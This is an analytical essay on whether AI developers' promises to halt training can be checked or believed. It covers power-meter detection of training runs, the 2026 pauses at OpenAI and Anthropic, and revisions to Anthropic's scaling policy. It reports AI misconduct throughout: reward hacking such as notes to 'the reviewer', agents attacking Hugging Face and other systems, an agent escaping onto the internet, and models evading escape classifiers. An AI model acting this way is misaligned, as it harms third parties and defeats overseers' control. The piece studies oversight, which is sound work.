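That is about 70 MW at Koopmanschap and Barten's ratio of power to chips. The estimates for Colossus alone differ by up to 300 MW, so no one could tell from the cooling equipment whether such a run had started or stopped there. The run would also use only about 3% of the computing power in the TPUs that Broadcom shipped in one quarter.

backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, called Kaplan's figure "really bad news" for international agreements that depend on monitoring computing. A reply by Vladimir Nesov pointed out that "most" leaves room for the strongest models, Mythos and Fable, to have used more. That is a fair correction, but a run several times larger would still fit inside the uncertainty about one big site.

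Measuring electricity on site works much better. In large training runs, thousands of chips calculate together and then pause to exchange results, so their power use rises and falls about once a second. Serving customers produces no such rhythm, because requests arrive at random. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a method that follows this rhythm even when it speeds up or slows down. With a meter that takes at least two readings a second, the method detected at least 96% of training runs that nobody had tried to hide, using five minutes of data and with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Runs could be hidden, but the most effective ways of hiding them made training much less efficient.

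By those figures, the probability of a quiet meter is 0.99 if a site has stopped training and at most 0.04 if it hasn't. Five minutes of data would raise belief in a halt at that site from 50% to about 96%, nearly as much as the refused accounts raised belief in a restriction. The evidence comes from simulations, though, because real measurements at this scale are proprietary. The method also detects a rhythm rather than training itself, so other work, such as processing large batches of requests, could cause a false alarm.

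A larger problem is that the developer would have to let someone install the meter at every site where it could train. Even then, the meter is best suited to checking a complete stop. Kimpson and colleagues acknowledge that their detector would also pick up permitted training, such as the smaller runs that OpenAI kept going in August. The meter doesn't provide enough information to tell which run it had found or how large that run was.

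## The training pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both interrupted their training work several times in 2026, and decided for themselves when to stop and when to start again.

| Measure | Trigger | Length | Work that continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic discards part of an RL run, February | Signs of cheating in training | Three days of training lost | The same run, from an earlier checkpoint |
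| Anthropic freezes changes to its RL environments, April | Faulty environments | About a month | Probably training on environments that passed review |
| OpenAI pauses RL on models meant for deployment, late July | The Hugging Face breach | Two weeks | Other research and all sales |
| OpenAI holds its largest planned RL run, August | The breach, and Astra's hacking ability | Unknown | Smaller training runs and tests |
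| Anthropic pauses higher-risk RL environments, summer | Break-ins by Claude models during tests | Several weeks, longer for some | Training on other environments |
| OpenAI pauses work with its most capable models, September | An agent's escape onto the internet | 6 to 11 days | Work with weaker models |
| Anthropic delays pretraining its next model, November | None, according to Amodei | At least six weeks | Smaller-scale research |

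### Anthropic's rollback and freeze

In February Anthropic was training Mythos Preview with RL when it noticed signs of reward hacking, in which a model earns rewards without doing the task properly. The model was leaving notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It was also adding excessive disclaimers to exploit a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic went back to a checkpoint from before the model had picked up these habits, changed the environments that had led to them and resumed training, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The company lost three days of training.

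By spring Anthropic was producing RL environments faster than it could vet them. It also found that some runs had accidentally trained on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Developers try to avoid this because it may teach a model to hide its real reasoning. In April Anthropic froze all changes to its production RL environments for about a month and rebuilt the software behind them. It found problems in more than 10% of the environments and reinstated those only after fixing them. Anthropic doesn't mention stopping any training run during the freeze, so the main drawback was probably a month without new or improved environments.

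A later Anthropic experiment suggests why the freeze was worthwhile. Anthropic trained a model on 80 real environments that models had exploited or that reviewers had found exploitable. In simulations, the model tended to break out of its sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment for tests), attack other systems and tamper with its own reward. Anthropic's public models did not behave as badly in the same simulations. The experiment shows that bad environments can make a model dangerous, but it doesn't measure how much danger the freeze removed, because all of its environments were exploitable, whereas most production environments had passed review and some of the flagged ones only contained broken tasks.

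Some flaws remained afterward. Human reviewers sometimes dismissed the automated monitors' warnings as false alarms, so faulty environments stayed in use longer. Anthropic suspects such lapses contributed to the incidents it disclosed in the summer.

Anthropic also began a company-wide security effort in early April. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, rotated some researchers out of pretraining and RL, and paused most new product features. Each team had to meet set criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer. If the 150 engineers were away for ten weeks, the company gave up about 29 engineer-years of product work. At an assumed $1 million per engineer per year, that is $29 million, or less than six hours of Anthropic's second-quarter revenue. Postponing features may well have cost more.

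Neither the rollback nor the freeze was visible in Anthropic's release record. The company announced Mythos Preview within about two months of the rollback, and launched Fable 5, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 in the three months after the freeze. A halt low on the ladder can last a month without delaying a launch enough for outsiders to notice.

### OpenAI's first pause

According to *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026), OpenAI discovered on July 20 that its agents were attacking Hugging Face. It immediately stopped using frontier models in its research clusters for any run that could execute code or reach the internet through tools. It fairly quickly restored a more limited way of running code, then decided case by case which other work could resume. In late July it also began a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its newest models meant for deployment.

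On August 7 OpenAI determined that Astra might have Critical hacking ability. It told reporters that it was pausing some of its work on the model, and a White House official said the company had "voluntarily informed the administration" of its plans to delay the release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI gave its full account on August 18, after the two-week pause had ended, and also disclosed that its largest planned RL run was on hold.

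OpenAI's own rules probably required only some of this. The halt clause in the Preparedness Framework could explain the paused work on Astra, but it doesn't easily explain the two-week pause, which began more than a week before OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra. The company also told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Most likely, its leaders decided to stop because carrying on looked unsafe, without any rule that clearly obliged them to. This counts in OpenAI's favor, but it also means they could decide differently next time.

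OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no total. An upper limit is easy to calculate. On the sixfold estimate of yearly progress used earlier, a developer that stopped everything for two weeks would fall behind an identical rival by a factor of

6^(14/365) ≈ 1.07.

OpenAI stopped only part of its work, so it presumably lost less than 7%. Altman said OpenAI still expected to launch new models soon but that the pause would affect later releases, according to a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai (刘, 2026, *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*). OpenAI released Astra broadly about two weeks later.

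The monitoring that OpenAI introduced at the same time may cost more than the pause. Detectors check the model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators, which use more computing power. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. For the most serious alerts, staff should then pause the activity unless they establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This is effectively a promise to halt on a very small scale, with a much clearer trigger than the one in the Preparedness Framework.

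OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% of the inference computing that it monitors. RL uses a lot of inference, because the model has to attempt each task before it can earn a reward. If inference makes up 60% of a run's computing (another assumption), monitoring adds

0.20 × 0.60 = 12%.

On the same chips, a run that would have taken 117 days would then take 131. This two-week delay is as long as the pause itself, and OpenAI would face a similar delay on every later run of that size.

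OpenAI continued smaller-scale training during the halt, partly to test its safeguards and gather evidence about how its models behaved. News coverage sometimes made the halt sound broader than it was. For example, the summary of *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) refers to OpenAI pausing "frontier training efforts".

### OpenAI's second pause and the restart

On September 20 an OpenAI agent in a training run got onto the internet through a gap in the company's network restrictions. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It promised to keep the pause until it had confirmed the fix and attacked its own system to look for other gaps, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). Micah Carroll, who leads part of OpenAI's preparedness work, described the scope slightly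 differently, writing that "all inference" for those models had stopped.

This was the broadest halt of the year on either description, and it came close to the third rung of the ladder, a stop to all frontier training. OpenAI resumed RL training and internal use of its frontier models on October 1, so the wider pause lasted at most 11 days, or 6 if it began on the day OpenAI announced it.

OpenAI disclosed the restart in a blog post on October 23, according to *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, a Reuters story carried by KSL. (The story dates the escape to September 2, but Kahn and IANS both give September 20.) The company took five days to announce that something had gone wrong and 22 days to announce that training had resumed. During those 22 days, anyone relying on its September statement would have believed that its strongest models were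 idle.

It is unclear what happened to the large run that OpenAI had put on hold in August. KSL reported that RL on frontier models had resumed, but didn't mention that run. If it began on October 1, OpenAI had held it back for at least 44 days, slightly longer than the six weeks that Anthropic announced in November. It may instead have begun in September, begun later in a different form, or never begun at all.

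Only three days before the October restart, OpenAI had proposed requiring safety documentation for frontier RL. But it called full safety cases "an aspirational north star", so the restart did not necessarily meet that standard. Safety cases can also fail, as the one OpenAI already had for its training did in the September escape. It assumed that the model could not reach the live internet.

Kahn concluded that the security improvements OpenAI made after July were insufficient, and Steven Adler similarly complained that preventative controls were missing. The September escape supports both criticisms, since OpenAI had ended its first pause before it found this gap. The improvements may still have helped, because the September escape involved one agent sending queries to a public chatbot, while hundreds of agents took part in the July attack.

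### Anthropic's summer pause

Anthropic also paused training in the summer, after Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during tests. For several weeks it stopped using its higher-risk RL environments on unreleased models. During the pause it built a classifier to detect escape attempts and adapted the classifier so that training would not reward the model for evading it. Most RL had resumed by August 31, but some environments still needed a manual review or a better version of the classifier.

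The company also paused outside cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models and briefly stopped its own. OpenAI's September pause covered evaluations too. Stopping such tests makes sense when they are causing break-ins, but it also delays safety work. In August, OpenAI tried to limit such delays by moving its safety and alignment work to the more secure systems first.

The timing of Anthropic's disclosure is awkward. On August 19, the day after OpenAI's announcement, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's position that its guardrails prevented the kind of misaligned behavior that might call for such a pause. On August 31, Anthropic revealed that it had paused some of its own RL for several weeks. Part of that pause was still in force that day, so some environments were almost certainly already switched off on August 19.

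Strictly speaking, the two statements are compatible, because OpenAI had stopped RL on entire models while Anthropic had stopped using certain environments. But someone who read Anthropic's position in mid-August would probably have wrongly concluded that the company had seen no need to pause any training.

### Anthropic's pretraining delay

Unlike the other pauses, the delay that Amodei announced on November 30 was not a response to an incident. Anthropic put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to work on security and alignment. Smaller-scale research continued, so Lifland expects the delay to slow dangerous capabilities very little.

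The delay is more impressive in one way because there was no incident. After a break-in, a company has strong reasons to stop that have little to do with caution about future models. It has to find the fault, reassure the victims and avoid a repeat while regulators are watching. Anthropic was under no such immediate pressure in November and could have started the run on schedule.

It also makes the reason harder to check. The victim of the Hugging Face breach could confirm that it happened, but outsiders have only Anthropic's word that it delayed pretraining for safety and not for some other reason, such as late chips. There is no sign that its chips were late, and moving so many technical employees to other projects would be an odd response if they were.

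Anthropic also had a political reason for the delay. Amodei's essay proposes principles for AI legislation, including limits on the pace of development, and presents the company's voluntary measures as "a demonstration of our belief in these principles". A developer that wants the government to slow everyone down gains credibility by slowing down first. So Anthropic expected something in return, though that doesn't make the delay insincere.

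In the same essay, Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He evidently regards a six-week delay to one run as part of normal, careful development, not as a step toward a general halt. Häggström considered even 84 days of complete stops hopelessly inadequate, so he would have even less reason to be satisfied with a single delay half as long while other research continues.

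### Disclosure and outside review

The companies announced some of these measures while they were still in force and others only months afterward.

| Measure | When the public learned of it | Outside review | Stated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's rollback | August 31, about six months later | None known | Three days of training |
| Anthropic's freeze | August 31, four to five months after it began | None known | None |
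| OpenAI's two-week pause | In outline by early August, in detail on August 18 | METR and Redwood Research, on the breach | "Great cost and delays", without a figure |
| OpenAI's held run | August 18 | None known | As above |
| Anthropic's summer pause | August 31, after most of it had ended | METR, planned, on the incidents | None |
| OpenAI's second pause | September 25, within five days | METR and Redwood Research, on security | None |
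| Anthropic's pretraining delay | November 30, before most of it had passed | None known | No figure |

Both companies have let outsiders examine their incidents. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their work, which focused on how the agents behaved between July 7 and July 13, before OpenAI had paused anything. OpenAI removed nothing important to the investigators' conclusions, except where they noted otherwise.

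In October the same two organizations reported finding several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system, according to KSL. This comes closer to checking a pause, because it is evidence of whether the company had fixed enough to resume training. But they published the findings on October 22, three weeks after training restarted. If OpenAI had needed their approval to restart, its second pause might have lasted much longer than 11 days.

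Anthropic said in August that it was also planning an independent review of the incidents with METR. Separately, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed what the company had written about misalignment that month. They call their review "relatively lightweight" and based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review, but did neither.

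METR had much more access when it studied how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but it wasn't checking pauses there either. The study suggests that confidentiality could be an obstacle to such checks. According to METR, Anthropic said its redactions were meant to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". To confirm a halt, an inspector would need to know which runs a company had planned, how large they were and where the chips had gone instead, and competitors would value that information just as much.

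Outsiders can also discover an incident on their own more easily than a training pause, because an agent that attacks someone else's system leaves traces there, while pausing a training run does not. For example, Kahn noted that Transluce, an independent research firm, had reported evidence that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on September 19 and 20.

### How much the pauses prove

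The pauses seem to have been more than publicity. OpenAI slowed down when it had good business reasons to keep its most important training runs going. Its revenue grew 18% between the first and second quarters, to $6.7 billion, but its operating loss widened from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion, and some investors were disappointed that it was falling behind Anthropic.

Some online commenters quoted by 刘 suspected marketing, and others wondered whether "paused for safety" would become the standard excuse for a training run that had gone badly. Such an excuse seems unlikely for the two-week pause, because the breach was real, outside investigators had studied it, and OpenAI later released its next model. A company looking for a flattering excuse also wouldn't choose to admit that its agents had attacked other organizations. An excuse is harder to rule out for the large run on hold, because any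 results are not public.

But the pauses slowed the companies' progress only a little. If OpenAI's two pauses had stopped all its research for a combined 25 days, it would have fallen behind an identical rival by a factor of 1.13. They stopped much less research than that. "But neither is stopping," Axios wrote of OpenAI and Anthropic in August, and this was still true in November.

None of the year's halts was both broad and long. OpenAI stopped nearly all work with its most capable models in September, but for less than two weeks. The longer measures, such as Anthropic's pretraining delay, each affected a single run or one part of training. No developer stopped all capabilities research. The pauses are therefore good evidence that a developer will suspend particular work for days or weeks, but weak evidence about whether it would suspend all capabilities research for months.

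The companies also decided for themselves when it was safe to resume training, and OpenAI got this wrong at least once. Its staff had strong reason to find the remaining gaps before they restarted training in August, since another escape would embarrass them badly, but they missed one. An honest company can end a halt too early because it overestimates its repairs.

In most of these halts, engineers also knew how to tackle the problem. Anthropic could repair faulty environments, and OpenAI could close a gap in its network. Each company could estimate when the work would be finished, so it could stop without risking an indefinite delay. A developer that found its model was misaligned, and didn't know why, could not make that estimate. OpenAI came nearest to this situation when it held back its largest run until it had more evidence of alignment, and that is the halt whose ending is still unclear.

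## Why a promise to halt is harder to believe

When a developer promises to halt, it doesn't yet know what stopping will cost, so outsiders have to judge whether it will still want to keep the promise when the time comes.

A developer that follows its own interests will keep a promise if

C ≤ pL + S.

- C: what keeping the promise costs the developer
- p: the chance that outsiders detect a breach
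- L: what the developer loses if they do, such as customers, staff or a court case
- S: what the developer itself gains by keeping the promise, even if nobody is watching

The numbers below are invented and the units are arbitrary.

| Promise | C | p | L | S | pL + S | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict deployment | 2 | 0.9 | 5 | 0 | 4.5 | Keeps it |
| Halt development | 6 | 0.3 | 5 | 1 | 2.5 | Breaks it |

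The promise to halt fails mainly because halting costs so much. Raising p to 0.9 would not be enough, since the expected loss from breaking the promise would be 5.5, still less than the halt's cost of 6. Detection would have to be certain, or L would have to rise to about 17. But if the halt cost only 2, as a short or narrow one might, the developer would keep its word even with p at 0.3. A restriction that cost 6, perhaps because it lasted for years, would fail despite being easy to check.

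A broken promise to halt is detected only if outsiders notice that the work has continued and agree that the condition for stopping had been met. If there is a 50% chance that they notice and a 60% chance that they then agree, the chance of detection, p, is 0.3. Both are more likely with a restriction on deployment, because anyone can see that a model is on sale and can then test it for the dangerous ability.

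### How the cost grows after the promise

Economists call a plan time-inconsistent if it is the best one to announce but later stops being the best one to follow. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott, 1977) gives the example of a flood plain. A government doesn't want people to build houses there, so it announces that it won't pay for flood defenses. But if people do build, its best choice is to protect the houses. People foresee this, so they build despite the announcement.

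A halt promise has the same problem, because the developer gains some trust immediately but gives up nothing until a model crosses a danger threshold. Most thresholds measure capability, so that model is probably the best the company has ever built. If a developer would have lost 1 by stopping in the year of the promise but would lose 6 by stopping when a model reaches the threshold, and its pL + S is 2.5, it can promise sincerely and still go back on the promise.

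Much of what a company does before it has to keep its promise makes halting even more damaging to it. Anthropic, for example, has made $895 billion of spending commitments that it can meet only if its revenue keeps rising steeply, which a halt would make less likely. As AI speeds up research, a halt of the same length also leaves a developer further behind its rivals.

A developer that promises to restrict deployment must also keep that promise when the model is most valuable. But it can still use the model internally, so it gives up sales while keeping most of its research progress.

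The conflict is sharpest for AI that automates AI research. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) interprets Anthropic's share-sale filing to mean that the company's core business plan is "closing the loop", meaning AI that improves AI, and that it will lose to rivals if it doesn't get there. If that reading is right, Anthropic's business depends on the very event that should make it most cautious.

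Thomas Schelling's *Arms and Influence* (1966) describes removing one's own way out as a remedy for this kind of problem. An army that burns the bridge behind it can't retreat, so its enemies believe it will fight. A developer that writes its own safety framework still has a way out, because it can rewrite the framework whenever it likes.

This calls for a small change to the condition. If A is what the developer loses by openly withdrawing its promise, it follows through only if

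C ≤ min(pL, A) + S.

Suppose outsiders are certain to detect a breach, so pL is 5, but the developer loses only 2 by withdrawing the promise. It compares 6 with 2 + 1 and withdraws. Better detection can't prevent this, because a company that changes its policy in public isn't hiding a breach.

### Anthropic's pause commitment, 2023 to 2025

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the best-documented case of a company promising to halt and later withdrawing the promise. The first version, from September 2023, defined a series of AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each a set of safeguards for models of a given capability. It committed Anthropic to pausing development and deployment if the company couldn't put the required safeguards in place before reaching the next level. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research organization GovAI, Anthropic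 promised the public that it would not train or deploy models that could cause a catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable.

The promise had an exception from the start. In 2023 the exception covered only an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless actor was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help stop them. In October 2024 Anthropic widened the exception so that it could lower its own safeguards if another developer passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then also press the US government to regulate.

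| Version | Date | Changes that affect a halt |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Introduces the pause commitment, with a narrow exception |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Widens the exception, adds a threshold for AI research, and extends the testing interval from three months to six |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | Splits the AI research threshold in two and drops a promise to define tests for the next level in advance |
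| 2.2 | May 2025 | Excludes sophisticated insiders from the threats that ASL-3 security must stop |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Drops the pause commitment and promises delays only in two situations that depend on competitors |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | Adds that Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases, and redefines the AI research threshold |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | Lets an independent trust request outside reviews of risk reports |
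| 3.3 | May 2026 | Revises the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | Revises the AI research threshold again and limits who must receive fully unredacted risk reports |

The triggers related to autonomy and AI research changed most. In 2023, a model able to replicate itself and adapt on its own would have automatically triggered stricter safeguards. Version 2.0 made this capability a "checkpoint" that would prompt more testing and faster preparation of stronger safeguards, without automatically requiring those safeguards. Counting that change, five of the eight revisions altered a threshold of this kind. Anthropic gave reasonable explanations each time, and in the July revision it admitted that the research threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". But a promise to halt is hard to rely on if its trigger keeps changing.

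Anthropic also loosened a rule after a smaller lapse. In the policy's online history, the company records that it once finished a round of tests three days late, then doubled the interval between tests so that staff wouldn't have to rush them (Anthropic, 2026). The delay hardly mattered, and the change may well have improved the tests, but the company was again free to adjust a rule it had broken.

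The policy did produce results in these years. In May 2025 Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards, mainly filters against chemical and biological weapons and better protection of model weights, although it was not sure that its models had crossed the threshold. Anthropic has since said that it could feasibly introduce these safeguards on its own and at reasonable cost. This fits the condition well, because an inexpensive precaution is worth taking even on doubtful evidence.

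### Why Anthropic withdrew the commitment

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on February 24, 2026, gives a collective action problem as the main reason against one company pausing alone. The danger to the world depends on every developer, so if one careful company paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The careful company would also lose the ability to do safety research on the strongest models. Anthropic wrote that this situation had not yet arisen but seemed likely enough to prepare for.

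In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave three further reasons:

- Its tests had left it in a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests weren't strong enough to prove that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that better models were out before they finished.
- It faced "an anti-regulatory political climate". Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, and this mostly hadn't happened.
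- Some requirements at higher levels were "very hard to meet unilaterally". The research organization RAND describes its strictest security standard as "currently not possible" and says that developers would probably need help from national security agencies to reach it.

Anthropic could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but said this would undermine the spirit of the policy. It also argued that the old rules gave its staff a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could oblige the company to pause.

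The condition predicts all of this. The collective action problem means that C is high, and the tests' ambiguity is a reason for p to be low. Anthropic concluded that it was unlikely to keep the promise and withdrew it.

The timing is also consistent with time inconsistency. On February 10 Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower of its two AI research thresholds, but that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult". Crossing it would have required an "affirmative case", a document identifying the main misalignment risks and explaining how the company had reduced them. Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed both the threshold and the requirement. However, a company that saw its rules becoming unworkable, and wanted to admit it before breaking them, would have acted at about the same time. Anthropic also published a sabotage risk report for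 Opus 4.6 on February 10, keeping a commitment it had made when it launched Opus 4.5, which makes it less likely that the company was simply avoiding the work.

### What survived

Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic writes of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The table follows version 3.1, and Anthropic has since revised some thresholds.

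| Danger | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Help with known types of chemical or biological weapon | Maintain or improve the ASL-3 safeguards | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams don't become much more dangerous |
| Help with novel weapons | Apply safeguards at least as strong to more kinds of use | Make the same argument for well-resourced groups, probably with security against theft by states |
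| Sabotage by AI systems that companies rely on | Report on the systems' abilities and behavior, and on how Anthropic monitors them | Make a strong argument that the systems won't carry out sabotage |
| Automated AI research | Do ambitious security research, log and monitor critical development work, assess alignment, and publish externally reviewed reports | Make a strong argument that models don't have dangerous goals and that users and insiders can't cause a catastrophe with them |

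The first two rows still restrict deployment, but only lightly, because the models stay on sale with filters and vetted exemptions. The plans for sabotage and automated research consist of monitoring, research and disclosure. None of the four includes an unconditional promise to withhold a model or stop developing one. Williams and Freund point out that it isn't even clear whether Anthropic would pause if it failed to carry out its own plans.

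The revision weakened the old policy's promises to hold back both release and development. Anthropic kept the safeguards it had already built, which cost little more to maintain.

Anthropic still promises to "delay AI development and deployment as needed" in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, which since version 3.1 has meant models that cross the automated research threshold:

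1. Anthropic is in the lead. It has such a model or will have one imminently, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow. It will then delay until it can strongly argue that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes that it has a significant lead.
2. Its competitors are all careful. Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument. It will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good.

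In a third situation, a competitor introduces a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost. Anthropic promises a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily a delay.

Both delay promises apply when the company would lose relatively little by stopping, because its rivals are either far behind or under similar constraints. That makes them easier to believe than the promise they replaced. With C at 2 instead of 6, the developer in the example would keep its word. But the two promises cover few real cases. American rivals are rarely more than a few months behind, so Anthropic can hardly have clear evidence of a long lead. Establishing that rivals are under similar constraints requires strong evidence about the internal safety arguments of every serious competitor, and companies seldom publish those in full.

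In April, version 3.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) added that the company "would strongly consider pausing" in cases outside these situations. Anthropic called this a clarification because version 3.0 had not stopped it from pausing. The added sentence describes an intention without committing the company to anything. The delay clauses are the same in version 3.4, which was still the latest when Anthropic (2026) updated its policy page on December 2.

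According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026), Anthropic said in an October 19 roadmap that policies against deploying dangerous models might need an added element to deal with the pace of research. It plans to publish a framework on this by January 15, 2027.

### The argument over version 3.0

The simplest complaint is that Anthropic let people believe it had made a firmer promise than it had. Many took the pause commitment as binding despite the exception, and Williams and Freund say Anthropic failed to correct them. Some of those people now trust the remaining promises less. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, acknowledged that its biggest change was moving away from "implied unilateral commitments" to pause. Others dispute the word "implied" because they read the old text as a plain commitment.

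Critics also worry that the new policy will draw less attention to dangerous models. Under the old policy, releasing one in breach of the rules would have caused a scandal and perhaps brought in regulators, while pausing would have shown that the company took the danger seriously and might have moved others to act. Under the new policy, Anthropic can publish a report admitting that the risk is high and carry on, which is unlikely to cause the same reaction. Other companies modeled their frameworks on Anthropic's and may also drop their promises without adopting its new reports.

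Williams and Freund defend Anthropic's decision to drop the promise and explain why, because they think the alternatives were worse. If Anthropic had kept the promise and paused, it would have fallen behind. If it had kept the promise and used the exception, it would have had a reason to argue that its own contribution to the risk was small even when it wasn't. Williams and Freund's first reaction to the update was "rather negative", but they had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause, so they felt they had lost little.

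Williams and Freund's comparison seems right if a unilateral pause really was out of the question. An unreliable promise can do harm, because regulators and employees may count on it and neglect other protections. But the comparison leaves out a narrower promise that Anthropic could keep. Williams and Freund themselves suggest that the company could have committed to minimum spending on its safety goals, or to board approval before deploying models above a certain capability. Anthropic might also have promised shorter or narrower halts, such as stopping a given type of training until it had repaired a known fault. It later halted training in this way several times without having promised to.

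Critics also said that if the problem was collective action, Anthropic should have been pushing much harder for regulation. That criticism has weakened since November, when Amodei proposed legislation that would include "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement", which means stopping AI from improving itself without human involvement. The company's own argument implied that it should do this, though the proposal doesn't restore the promise.

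### The company as judge of its own trigger

A halt over misalignment also depends on evidence that people can interpret in different ways. A chemist can check a model's instructions for making a nerve agent, but a model that behaves well in every test may be well aligned or may recognize the tests. Anthropic warns in its policy that once AI does much of the research behind risk assessments, it might manipulate "much of the key evidence". A developer that wants to continue can usually find an honest expert who thinks the evidence is inconclusive.

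The automated research threshold shows how close the judgment can be. Since April 2026, one way to cross it has been for the pace of AI progress to double, plausibly because of automated research. Anthropic's August risk report put the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), METR calculated that the figures in Anthropic's private report implied a factor of 1.97. Most of the relevant researchers at both organizations still leaned toward thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold.

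This could happen without anyone acting in bad faith, since the estimate of 1.97 is below the threshold of 2. But if reaching 2 had required Anthropic to stop all capabilities research, the halt would have depended on a difference of 0.03 in an estimate the company made from its own confidential data.

On November 9 Anthropic said that its newest model, Mythos 5.2, probably did not meet the threshold on its own. The next day it told investors that the company had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. These statements can both be true, because the policy also counts progress the company expects. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, and outsiders can't see the forecasts behind the decision.

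Anthropic declared the threshold met before its current models had clearly reached it, and it might have been slower to do so if the declaration had required a pause. This is some evidence for its argument about incentives. The tradeoff for that candor is that the declaration now has much milder consequences. It may satisfy half of the first delay clause, since Anthropic expects to build models that qualify, but the company would also need clear evidence that no competitor was close.

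At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (the executive in charge of the scaling policy) make "the ultimate determination" on whether a risk assessment is adequate and what to do next. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake, must approve a risk report only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on what competitors are doing. An outside firm checks each year whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not whether its decisions were right. The board can change the policy after consulting the trust, and may publish the new version on the day it takes effect.

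Anthropic's ownership makes these few people more powerful than they would be at an ordinary company. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that the trust generally chooses a majority of the board, while the founders control 50.1% of the votes on most other stockholder matters. Mowshowitz adds that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The law also requires Anthropic to balance stockholders' financial interests against its public purpose. Impatient investors therefore couldn't easily force the founders to end a halt, but few others could make the founders start one if they didn't want to.

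### What a halt reveals about a developer

A promise is about what a company will do later, while a signal is an action that outsiders can observe now and that one kind of company is more likely to take than another. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) explains how signals work in education. If able workers can get a degree more easily than less able workers, employers can learn something about a worker's ability from the degree, even if the course taught nothing useful.

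Halts can work in the same way. Suppose outsiders believe there is a 20% chance that a developer is cautious, with S at 5, and an 80% chance that it is not, with S at 1. When the condition for a halt arises, a cautious developer stops 90% of the time. The other kind stops 10% of the time, perhaps because its training run was failing anyway. Outsiders who see a genuine halt should then put the chance that the developer is cautious at

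(0.9 × 0.2) ÷ (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) ≈ 69%.

Observers learn almost nothing about whether a developer is cautious when it keeps a restriction that requires little sacrifice, because cautious and less cautious developers would both keep it. If cautious developers keep the restriction 95% of the time and less cautious ones 90%, seeing a developer keep it raises the estimated probability that the developer is cautious from 20% to 21%.

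| Response | Chance that the developer follows through | Chance that it is cautious, once outsiders see this |
|---|---|---|
| Restriction | 91% | 21% |
| Halt | 26% | 69% |

Because a halt is so costly, a promise to halt is harder to believe, but an actual halt is more informative. If outsiders cannot confirm the halt, however, it is little better as a signal than an announcement.

In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997), James Fearon divided the costly signals governments send in a crisis into two types. Leaders can tie their hands, for example by making a public threat that would be humiliating to abandon, or they can sink costs by spending money they can't recover, for example to mobilize troops. Tying hands changes what leaders will want to do later, whereas sinking costs only shows how much they care.

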